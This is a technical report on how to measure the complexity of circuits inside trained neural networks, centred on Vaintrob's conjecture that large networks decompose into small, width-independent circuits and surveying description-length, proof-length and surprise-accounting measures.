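# Measuring the complexity of a neural network circuit

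## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to say a network is made of simple ones?

A circuit is a part of a trained neural network that carries out one piece of the network's computation, such as detecting a curve in an image or recalling a single fact. Circuits are a main subject of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. In 2026 Dmitry Vaintrob of Principles of Intelligence conjectured that a large network decomposes into small circuits, each simple in a way that does not depend on the size of the network. Vaintrob's theory gives a measure of complexity for a whole network that learns one task, but not for a circuit inside a larger network. Several other measures could apply to such a circuit: the number of bits needed to describe it, the number of weights left after pruning, a statistical quantity called the local learning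 coefficient, and the effective rank of the circuit's matrices.

### Networks, weights and loss

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer is the network's width. Doubling the width of two adjacent hidden layers from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons quadruples the number of weights between them, from one million to four million.

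The weights start as random numbers. Training then adjusts them by gradient descent, in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a researcher can record every weight, activation and loss value, and that the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of how they interact.

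To find out what a part of a network does, researchers often use ablation, which means removing the part or replacing its activations with something uninformative, and checking whether the output changes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass through the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons, then, contribute little to any one output, as we would expect if different parts of the network work on different inputs. Researchers have to choose whether an increase of 2.9% is small enough to ignore. The error or extra loss they accept is called the tolerance, usually written ε, and the choice of ε can make a circuit look simpler or more complicated.

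### Two meanings of "circuit"

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights that connect them. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, sometimes a single neuron and sometimes a weighted combination of several. The paper's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, where each neuron in one family responds to curved boundaries at a different orientation. A simpler curve detector in an earlier layer feeds such a neuron through a five-by-five grid of weights, and the strong positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve. The researchers tested their understanding by setting all the weights by hand to implement the algorithm they had found in the network, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. Many of the circuits they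 studied have fewer than a dozen features.

The same essay also reported a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make subgraphs hard to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues attributed the mixing to superposition, in which features or circuits share neurons so that a layer can store more of them than it has neurons.

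If circuits share neurons they may also share individual weights, and a subgraph can't express that. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore define a mechanism as a share of the weights. They write all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and look for parameter components, vectors of the same length that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

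One example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but on this view a single vector implements the fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output when the network uses the fact, and ablating the vector should not affect the output on any other input.

The two definitions differ in how they treat a single connection. A subgraph either contains the connection or leaves it out, while parameter components can split its weight, so that a weight of 0.7 is the sum of 0.5 from one circuit and 0.2 from another. Any division of the connections into separate subgraphs is also a division of the weight vector, because each component can copy the weights of its own subgraph and be zero elsewhere. But a division of the weight vector doesn't correspond to separate subgraphs if two circuits share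 a connection.

Researchers disagree about how much sharing goes on in real networks. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of open language models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. They found that the vectors for the models' tokens (words and pieces of words) overlap, and that the overlap shrinks in proportion to one over the width, as their account of superposition predicts. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, takes back much of the case that *Zoom In* had made for superposition in neurons. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the strongly positive or strongly negative activations of a neuron) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but acknowledges that the figure depends on how weak activations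 are treated and what counts as one thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Liu, Liu and Gore measured token vectors in a space with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, while Cammarata looked at neurons inside the layers. The token vectors could overlap even if every neuron had a single function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give further support for working with neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that the neurons of language models form as sparse a set of units as the features that sparse autoencoders extract, and they used the neurons to trace circuits. (A sparse autoencoder is a second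 network trained to separate superposed features.) Still, a complexity measure that applied only to sets of whole neurons would settle the dispute by definition, so it makes sense to keep both meanings of "circuit".

### Why a division needs a measure of complexity

Neither definition determines how to divide a network into circuits. The whole network can count as one circuit, since it is a subgraph and a single component that adds up to the network's weights θ. Each weight can also count as its own circuit, since single weights are subgraphs and together add up to θ. There are infinitely many other choices, because for any vector v with the same number of entries as θ, even a meaningless one, the components v and θ − v add up to θ exactly.

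Ablation rules out many of these, since removing a random v will usually break the network. But it does not rule out the two extremes. If the whole network is one circuit, there is never an unused part to remove, so the decomposition always passes the ablation test. If each weight is its own circuit, a researcher can list the weights that matter for each input and ablate the rest without harm. This list is correct but about as hard to understand as the original network.

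Braun and colleagues also object that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Their remedy comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the best account of some data is the shortest one. They want a network's components to be faithful (they add up to the network's weights), minimal (as few as possible reproduce the network's behaviour on its training data) and simple (each involves as little computational machinery as possible).

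Treating the whole network as one circuit is faithful and minimal, since there is only one component, but that component is as complicated as the network. Treating each weight as its own circuit is also faithful, and the components are as simple as possible, but almost any input needs a huge number of them. A good division has to balance the number of components against the complexity of each, which requires a numerical measure of complexity. Braun and colleagues use a penalty based on the rank of the component's matrices, and a different measure would lead to a different division of the network.

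### Priors and posteriors

The conjecture grew out of Bayesian learning theory, in which learning means updating probabilities. The prior is how likely each setting of the weights is before any data come in, and the posterior is how likely each setting is once the data are taken into account. A common prior is an independent Gaussian (bell curve) for each weight.

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, define complexity using a particularly simple posterior. They keep only the networks in the prior whose average squared error on the target function is at most ε, and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. Drawing many random networks from the prior and discarding those with error above ε would give a sample from this posterior. The remaining networks are relatively common if the function is easy for the architecture and extremely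 rare if it is hard. The paper's width-independent measure, the reduced entropy, expresses this rarity per neuron.

The prior also acts as regularisation, the pressure towards small weights that practitioners add to training. Under a Gaussian prior with variance σ², the log-probability of a set of weights is a constant minus the sum of their squares divided by 2σ². The log-probability therefore falls in proportion to the square of each weight, and it falls faster when σ is smaller. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of squares.

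### Two infinite-width limits

Theorists often let a network's width go to infinity because many neurons can be easier to describe together than individually, just as physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many particles. Theorists can take this limit in more than one way, and the results differ greatly depending on how strongly the prior, or the random initialization in ordinary training, keeps the weights small as the width grows.

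Standard scaling leads to the kernel limit. Simon and colleagues explain how it arises. To keep activations from blowing up, the starting weights shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width. Training then moves every hidden weight by a negligible amount, yet the tiny changes add up to a substantial change in the output. The hidden layers stay as the prior set them, and learning comes down to linear regression on a fixed set of features. (A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Here the score is fixed before the network has seen any labels.)

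This is enough for some tasks. *Mean field sequence*, an introduction by Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan, mentions that networks in the kernel limit can learn to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. But tasks that need several steps in sequence require more. Vaintrob and Hänni cite proofs about parities, functions that indicate whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. A small network can compute a parity, but the number of examples kernel methods need to learn one grows faster than any fixed power of the number of bits.

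The mean-field limit results from stronger regularisation. The main change is to divide the output by the width rather than by its square root. Each neuron then contributes so little that the hidden weights have to move a long way to fit the data, and the hidden layers adapt to the task. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 hidden neurons to imitate a network of three, on inputs with two coordinates. They kept the width fixed and multiplied the output by a constant. With the constant at 0.1, the neurons' weight vectors grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons. With the constant at 30, the weights hardly moved, though the loss also fell.

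In the mean-field limit, one describes the distribution of neurons in a layer instead of the individual neurons. Two conditions determine this distribution. Each neuron's behaviour depends statistically on a shared background, and that background is the sum of the neurons. Dmitry and Lauren show both conditions in a wide two-layer network with two inputs, whose trained neurons form a clover leaf when plotted as points in a plane. The researchers then trained 2,048 single neurons separately, each against the fixed background of the finished network. Together, these neurons formed the same clover leaf and gave a very similar loss. When the background came from a more kernel-like network, the separately trained neurons did not line up with it.

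Vaintrob explains how mean-field neurons can cooperate on complicated computations by giving them "jobs". Each neuron in a layer has one job from a finite list, and the weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers is drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on their two jobs. In a network that computes a logical formula, the jobs would be the gates of the formula, and a neuron with the job "A and B" would read from the neurons with job A and those with job B. The neurons are independent only once their jobs are given, and the arrangement of jobs can be as complicated as any algorithm.

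The picture also shows how complexity could not depend on width. Suppose two neighbouring layers each have 10,000 neurons and four jobs. There are 100 million weights between them, but a table of sixteen entries, one for each pair of jobs, specifies how to draw them all. Doubling the width to 20,000 raises the number of weights to 400 million, but the table still has sixteen entries. This is a simplification. The full theory replaces job labels with kernels that record how similarly a layer responds to each pair of inputs, and the number of possible jobs can grow with the number of training examples.

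### The decomposition conjecture

Vaintrob conjectured, in commentary on the paper with Hänni, that a large network decomposes into small circuits. Each circuit would have low complexity in a sense that does not depend on width, and the network's actual width would be effectively infinite for each one. The circuits would interact through shared resources and hierarchy, regularising one another, but would otherwise be independent. After accounting for this mutual regularisation, some circuits would behave as if in the mean-field limit and others as if in the kernel limit. Vaintrob's examples of candidate circuits in a language model are predicting a word from the one before it, continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text (induction), and counting forward through the days of the week.

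The claim about width can apply to finite networks because what counts as large depends on the task. A width of several thousand is very large for a circuit that counts days of the week, since the circuit has very little to learn. The same width may not count as large for the language model as a whole, which has far more to learn.

Mutual regularisation, the less familiar idea, arises because the circuits of one network have to share its weight norm. If training in effect allows a fixed total of squared weights and a hundred similar circuits divide it, each gets about a hundredth, so each is regularised much more heavily than if the network were learning that circuit alone. On this basis, Vaintrob expects mean-field behaviour in networks with standard scaling, which single-task theory would assign to the kernel limit. Vaintrob deliberately leaves the notion of a shared resource vague, and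 names one other such resource, entropy, which is roughly the freedom that the data leave to the weights.

Vaintrob and Hänni have proved a narrower result, that at fixed depth, infinitely wide mean-field networks and networks of polynomial width can learn the same targets from polynomially many examples (both polynomial in the number of input bits). The theorem is about a whole network learning one target, and Vaintrob says explicitly that one can't deduce from it how circuits behave when many run in parallel.

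The best experimental evidence also concerns a single task, modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like hours on a clock. Small networks trained on it in the ordinary way use a trigonometric trick. Dmitry and Lauren recount that Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel derived a closely related trick from mean-field theory, together with the statistical distribution of the weights, and that the prediction was accurate at large but finite width. So at least one circuit looks the same in a small trained network and in the infinite-width limit, but it is still a guess that large networks consist of such circuits.

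### Vaintrob's reservations

Vaintrob calls the picture a "cartoon" and does not expect it to be the full story, partly because the two limits can mix. They already do in Vaintrob's proof with Hänni, which splits the directions in a layer into a few active ones and many lazy ones. The data shape the active directions, while the lazy ones stay as random as the prior made them. A single circuit may contain both. For real networks, Dmitry and Lauren think asking which regime the model is in "doesn't make sense", because the distinction is only rigorous when widths are gigantic compared with the amount of training data. One can only ask which limit a particular mechanism resembles; for example, MNIST looks kernel-like and modular addition looks mean-field.

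Real training is also not Bayesian. Gradient descent follows a path from a starting point and stops somewhere, rather than drawing a network from the posterior. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training algorithms find the posterior. This may matter less than it seems, since mean-field theory has a version for gradient descent and Bayesian experiments often produce similar structures. But a solution that is very probable under the posterior could be hard to reach by gradient descent, and then a complexity measure based on the prior would wrongly predict which circuits a network is likely to contain.

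The reservation with the most recent evidence concerns circuits that depend on one neuron, or on a few without redundancy. Mean-field theory averages over many neurons, and these circuits have too few to average over. Vaintrob thinks there is much evidence that such circuits exist, with classic examples in vision models, and that they would need a separate theory.

In late 2026, Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single computational role or one that far outweighs the rest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neither result shows whether many neurons share each job, which averaging requires. But Shone and Dunlap also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong,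 which suggests that they do. Together, these findings fit Vaintrob's picture of a layer in which each neuron has one job that it shares with many others. I would not rely on this too heavily, though, because the neurons involved represent concepts *related* to the fact, and related neurons are not interchangeable copies.

Vaintrob's own hope is limited to the simpler mechanisms that spread over many neurons, such as induction.

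### Five tests for a measure of complexity

The wording of the conjecture limits which complexity measures could make it true. The five tests below are this report's interpretation of those limits, and Vaintrob does not state them.

1. *Duplicating neurons should not change the measure.* The conjecture needs a complexity that does not depend on width, and the easiest way to add width without adding anything else is to copy. Replace a neuron by two identical ones, halve the weights that lead out of each, and the network computes exactly what it did before. Do this throughout two neighbouring hidden layers and the number of weights between them quadruples. A plain count of weights therefore fails.

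2. *Rewriting the same computation in other coordinates should not change the measure.* Features may be directions that run across many neurons, and the choice of axes should not make a circuit simple or complicated. Some rewritings are harmless in any network: one can reorder the neurons of a layer, or double the weights into a ReLU neuron and halve the weights out of it. Where two matrices follow one another with no nonlinear function between them, one can also rotate the space in the middle and undo the rotation in the second matrix. Rotating the neurons themselves is another matter, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and the rotated network would usually compute something else. The test covers only changes that preserve the computation.

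3. *The measure should apply to a part of a network.* The conjecture assigns a complexity to each circuit, but a loss belongs to the whole network, and so does the reduced entropy as Vaintrob and Hänni define it. To measure a part, one has to say what the part's own task is and what the rest of the network does in the meantime: whether it stays fixed, adapts or disappears. Different answers can give one circuit different complexities.

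4. *The true division should have a lower total than any division that merges its circuits or splits them further.* Without this, a measure could rank circuits by complexity and still be no help in finding them. Suppose a network consists of two circuits of 100 weights each, and every input uses exactly one of them. Adding up the weights gives 200 for the true division, 200 for the merged network and 200 for a division into single weights, so the count has no preference. Now charge each input only for the pieces it uses, plus a small fee for naming each piece. The true division costs 100 weights and one fee, the merged network 200 weights and one fee, and the division into single weights 100 weights and 100 fees. The true division wins, but the charging rule did the work, and the measure of complexity was the same throughout. Researchers can run this test only where they know the true division,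 which in practice means small networks with a known structure.

5. *Researchers should be able to estimate the measure on a trained network.* Definitions that look harmless can be hopeless to compute. If the reduced entropy of a target is 1 and the width is 1,000, the prior probability of hitting the target is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10⁴³⁴, and no amount of random drawing will find an example. Braun and colleagues ran into a similar wall with ablation: to know exactly how much each component matters, they would have had to run the network once for every combination of components, which for 100 components is about 10³⁰ runs. They used an approximation based on gradients. Any practical measure will need some such shortcut, and the error of the shortcut has to be smaller than the difference in total between the divisions it is meant to compare.

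## How long is the shortest description of a circuit?

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to state it in an agreed code. By this measure, a circuit is simple if a short message can describe it. Braun and colleagues appeal to this idea when they ask for the shortest account of a network. But the length depends on the code and on which aspect of the circuit the message has to convey.

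### Codes, rules and programs

A code assigns a string of bits to every possible message. Suppose that half the neurons in a layer have job A, a quarter have job B, and an eighth each have jobs C and D. At two bits per job, a list of the jobs of 1,000 neurons takes 2,000 bits. If we write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, the list takes about 1,750 bits, and the receiver can still tell where each string ends because no string is the beginning of another. In general, the best string for a message with probability p has about −log₂ p bits. Conversely, a three-bit string suits a message with a probability of one in eight, so choosing a code amounts to choosing a probability distribution.

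Suppose a circuit has 20 weights, each stored in 8 bits. Listing them takes 160 bits. If the weights trace a cosine wave, as they can in a network that uses the trigonometric trick for modular addition, the sender can state a rule instead. This takes 8 bits to pick "cosine" from an agreed menu of 256 rules, and 8 bits each for the wave's height, frequency and starting point. One more bit tells the receiver whether a list or a rule follows, which brings the total to 33 bits for the rule and 161 for the list.

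Trained weights seldom follow a rule exactly. If three of the 20 don't fit the wave, the sender can correct them, using 5 bits for the number of corrections and, for each correction, 5 bits to identify the weight and 8 bits for its value. This raises the total from 33 bits to 77. If the three errors are within the tolerance, the sender can skip the corrections and the total stays at 33.

A description of this kind, first a model and then whatever the model gets wrong, is a two-part code. The minimum description length principle applies it to data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, write the cost of sending a set of labels to someone who already has the inputs as

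L(θ) − log₂ Q(labels | inputs, θ)

where L(θ) is the number of bits for the network's weights and Q is the probability that the network gives to the right labels. The second term is the usual loss for classifiers, measured in bits. A network that gives each right label a probability of one half leaves one bit per label still to send. Extra complexity in the weights is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss by more bits than it costs.

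The set of 256 rules was arbitrary. Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, replaces it with the set of all possible computer programs. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints the object and stops.

No program can compute this length for every object. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose Kolmogorov complexity is above a million bits. But then a program of little more than 10,000 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million. Researchers can still find upper limits, because any program that prints the object sets one, but they can't in general rule out a shorter program.

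Most objects have no short program. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible lists of 20 eight-bit weights but fewer than 2¹⁵⁰ programs shorter than 150 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. A short rule for a circuit's weights is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses the same counting argument to show that random labels can't be compressed, even by a network that has memorised them perfectly.

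### The weights, the function and the explanation

A description of a circuit could convey its weights, the function it computes, or an explanation of how the weights produce the function. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies mathematical explanations of neural networks, gives an example in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that shows how much these descriptions can differ in length. The example is a logic circuit with eight inputs, built from AND, OR and NOT gates, that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. The top half is a random tree of gates, the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, and an OR gate combines their outputs.

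Once the wiring is known, describing this circuit gate by gate takes 45 bits, one for each of the 15 AND or OR gates and one for each of the 30 places where a NOT gate could be. This corresponds to listing the weights of a neural network. The function has a far shorter description, "always TRUE". By ARC's count, explaining why these particular gates always give TRUE takes 23 bits. The explanation has to establish that the last gate is an OR and that the two halves mirror each other, but not which gates the random tree contains.

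Describing the function has the advantage that the description does not change if we duplicate neurons or rewrite the weights in other coordinates. But it leaves out most of what we would like to know about a circuit. A lookup table and a clever algorithm that give the same outputs compute the same function, so they have the same description length. Most work on neural networks has therefore tried to describe the weights or the explanation instead.

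### Weights with noise

A list of 8-bit weights wastes bits if the circuit works just as well when some of the weights are slightly off. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) proposed giving each weight only as much precision as it needs. Each weight gets a bell curve of acceptable values instead of a single value, and the curve is wide if the weight hardly matters and narrow if it matters a lot.

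A whole curve can take fewer bits to describe than it seems to need, because the receiver can recover some of the bits the sender used. The sender uses random bits to pick an exact value from each curve, then sends these values along with the network's remaining errors. The receiver now knows all the correct outputs and can run the same learning algorithm, recover the same curves and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried another message, so they don't count towards the length of this one. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this "bits back" argument to work by Wallace in 1990.

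If the agreed prior for a weight has mean m and standard deviation s, and the curve of acceptable values has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the net cost is

ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)² − s²) / 2s²

in natural units, which we multiply by 1.44 to get bits. Take a weight of 0.5 under a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the circuit needs the weight to within about 0.01, it costs 6.1 bits. If 0.5 either way is good enough, it costs only 0.6 bits. A weight that may take any value the prior would have produced costs nothing. Twenty weights of 0.5 thus cost 122 bits at the finer precision and 13 at the coarser one. (A theorem about the local learning coefficient describes how this kind of cost grows as the tolerance shrinks.)

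A width-independent measure has to subtract the bits that the sender gets back. In Vaintrob's picture of neurons with jobs, a table of sixteen entries determined how to draw 100 million weights. Specifying one particular draw would take hundreds of millions of bits. But if almost any other draw would work as well, the sender gets nearly all of those bits back, leaving roughly the number needed to describe the table.

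Hinton and van Camp's own version doesn't achieve this, because it gives every weight separate noise. If we duplicate a neuron and halve its outgoing weights, the two copies' outgoing weights can vary widely as long as their sum stays the same. Separate noise can't represent that constraint, so both copies need precise weights. The description therefore gets longer as the network gets wider, even though the computation hasn't changed.

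### Sending a network without sending its weights

Blier and Ollivier tried several codes on image classifiers. The task was to send the labels of a training set to someone who already had the images, so the length of any code that uses a network has to include the bits needed to communicate the network. Without a network, the 60,000 labels of MNIST take 199,000 bits, since each label is one of ten equally likely digits.

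| Code | MNIST labels (thousands of bits) | CIFAR-10 labels (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No network | 199 | 166 |
| Network with 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Network with compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Network with noisy weights | 22 to 24 | 89 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The prequential code, which gives clearly the shortest description, sends the labels without sending any weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and training procedure. The sender transmits a first batch of labels in full, and both train on it. The sender then encodes the next batch using the partly trained network's predicted probabilities, so well-predicted labels take few bits. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats for each remaining batch. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can reproduce the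 trained network.

The network's share of the bits is the total minus the bits needed to send the labels if the receiver had known the final network from the start. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this share as the area between the learning curve and its final level on a plot of loss against the number of examples. If the loss averages 2 bits per label for the first 1,000 labels and 0.1 bits after that, the network's share is about 1,900 bits, regardless of how many weights the network has.

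For years this subtraction was a plausible but unproven heuristic, since the message encodes only labels, not weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) still calls it useful but not rigorous. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proved that the network's share, averaged over possible training sets, is at least the description length of the trained weights in one particular code. That code gives short strings to weights that training often produces on the given inputs when the labels vary.

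The theorem requires the trained network to assign its training labels at least as high a probability as we would get by inferring them from the weights alone. This condition fails for networks that fit badly and for networks that memorise so thoroughly that the labels can be recovered from the weights.

Yang and colleagues tested the condition indirectly because they could not check it directly. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each network's share of the bits with how much worse it did on new images than on its training images. The correlation was 0.92, against 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. On CIFAR-100, three of 99 networks had a negative share, although a description length cannot be negative, and all three fitted their training data very poorly. The quantity predicts generalisation well, but this is only indirect evidence that it counts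 the bits in the weights.

The main difficulty in applying a prequential code to a circuit is that the code needs a learning curve, and a circuit inside a language model doesn't have its own. A researcher could train a fresh network on the circuit's task alone, or freeze the rest of the model and retrain only the circuit. The two curves could differ, because the frozen model may already supply useful inputs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) state in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that prequential bits depend on the learning algorithm. The same circuit would therefore count as simpler under an optimiser that finds it easily than under one that doesn't.

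### Short proofs

An explanation in words is hard to measure because its length depends on the writer and it may leave things out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) converts explanations into proofs. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input, and a better understanding should allow a shorter proof.

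The researchers trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers worked out that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number gets the most. They then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which guarantees some minimum accuracy, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it needs. They also tested the technique on 604 more models that output the largest number in lists of different lengths.

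The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and establishes the exact accuracy. A shorter strategy treats the network as a sum of separate paths, so it only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. It takes 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. The best of the even shorter strategies use the full explanation and take about 2²¹ operations, but they guarantee only 70.2%, or 34.9% without one trick for bounding sums.

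The looser guarantees partly reflect how far the networks deviate from the explanation. In the matrix that determines attention between numbers, a single pattern is about 600 times stronger than the next strongest. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee was tighter for networks where this pattern was more dominant.

But a proof can also be long for reasons that have little to do with the mechanism. It has to allow for the worst way small leftover errors could combine, even if they never combine that way. When the researchers simplified the attention matrix's factors one at a time, the errors they had to allow for were orders of magnitude larger than the actual ones, and the guarantee became worthless. A long proof may therefore mean a circuit is noisy rather than complicated.

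Later work applied the method to other networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare rival explanations of the same network. The new explanation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs than the older ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the method from attention to layers of ordinary neurons. In both cases, people still had to work out the explanations by hand.

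*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared set of features. The guarantees are still empty for whole models, but not for a single layer of neurons. The main obstacle is that several features act on the same neuron at once, and the proof has to allow for their interactions. The researchers trained a crosscoder with a penalty on these interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, the model retained 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. So the length of a proof depends on how circuits interact as well as on how complicated each one is. If circuits are as independent as the conjecture requires, proofs about them should be easier to shorten.

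### Counting surprises

ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks and has proposed surprise accounting instead, which only requires an explanation to make the network's behaviour unsurprising. The total surprise, measured in bits, is the surprise in the explanation (how many things had to work out for no apparent reason) plus the surprise that remains given the explanation. These two terms correspond to proof length and tightness, but both are in bits, so they can be added.

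With no explanation, the logic circuit that always outputs TRUE leaves 256 bits of surprise, one for each input that might have given FALSE. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, and the total falls to 107. Describing how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond takes another 15 bits and at first reduces the surprise by barely more than that. Stating that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other takes 7 more bits and completes the explanation. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 bits.

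The method also gives a criterion for when to stop looking. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in 2026, treats an explanation as complete if its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of selection the network went through in training. The smallest network it discusses has ten weights, finds the second-largest of two numbers, and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Explaining its accuracy takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that have to be equal to within one part in 2,048. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection.

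Progress beyond this size has been slow. ARC more or less understands a network of 32 weights but not one of 432. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) presented the more modest target of estimating a network's loss by deduction at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation. Even this is often hard for networks with a few hundred weights.

The 432-weight network contains parts with short descriptions. Two of its sixteen hidden neurons are almost cut off from the others and keep track of the largest number so far, using connections close to +1, +1, −1 and −1. Three more neurons build on them to find the maximum with one recent number left out. This is roughly what the decomposition conjecture would predict. However, most of the other eleven neurons are densely connected, and ARC could not account for the small deviations from the idealised values, which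 matter more as the computation gets longer. The short descriptions cover only idealised circuits, and nobody knows how many more bits it would take to describe the real ones.

### Describing features

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses description length to decide how finely to divide a network's activations into features. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation by listing the active features and their strengths. If k of D features are active and each strength takes B bits, the description takes at most about k(B + log₂ D) bits. For one autoencoder trained on the language model GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7-bit strengths, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Describing the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

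At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible input, so that only one is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the description length for this as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits. Their conclusion still holds, because the moderate dictionary gives the shortest description per token. But these figures leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which raw activations don't need. At 8 bits per entry, the 25,000-feature dictionary would give a shorter total description than raw activations only after roughly 39,000 tokens, and a dictionary with a feature for every possible input would never do so.

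On handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used features that look like pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries stored whole digits, and denser ones stored small fragments. The method also gives a rule for when to merge or split features. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time. If they are independent, describing them separately takes 0.94 bits per input, while using separate features for "A only", "B only" and "both" takes 0.95 bits. Keeping A and B is therefore slightly better, though the split would be better if we counted active features instead of bits. If A and B always occur together, a single merged feature takes only 0.47 bits, compared with 0.94 for describing them separately.

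A measure must behave this way to find boundaries, but here it applies to activations. It identifies which features to use as a circuit's nodes but doesn't measure how complicated the connections between them are. Researchers have since also used description length as a training objective for decomposing weights.

### Does the answer depend on the code?

Every figure so far depends on a choice of code. Hinton and van Camp discuss a case in which a few weights are close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. Suppose 17 weights are at 0 and three are at 1, each with noise of 0.05. If the prior is a single bell curve fitted to all 20 weights, the circuit takes 57 bits to describe. If the prior is a mixture of two narrow bell curves, one at 0 and one at 1, it takes 12.

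Hinton and van Camp don't count the bits needed to tell the receiver about the prior. This is reasonable for a large network, but not for 20 weights. At 8 bits per number, the single curve takes two numbers (16 bits) and the mixture takes five (40 bits). The totals become 73 bits for the single curve and 52 for the mixture, and 40 of those 52 bits describe the prior.

Other measures have the same problem. ARC counts one bit for noticing an OR gate, which assumes that the gate could only have been an AND or an OR. If it could have been any of the sixteen possible two-input gates, the count would be four bits. Prequential codes assume that the receiver already has the learning algorithm, and *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that we must add that algorithm's length to get an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity.

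The standard reply is that the choice of programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. We can run a program written in language A in language B by putting an interpreter for A in front of it, so the shortest program in B is longer than the shortest in A by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction. The interpreter doesn't depend on the object being described, so the difference becomes negligible for large enough objects.

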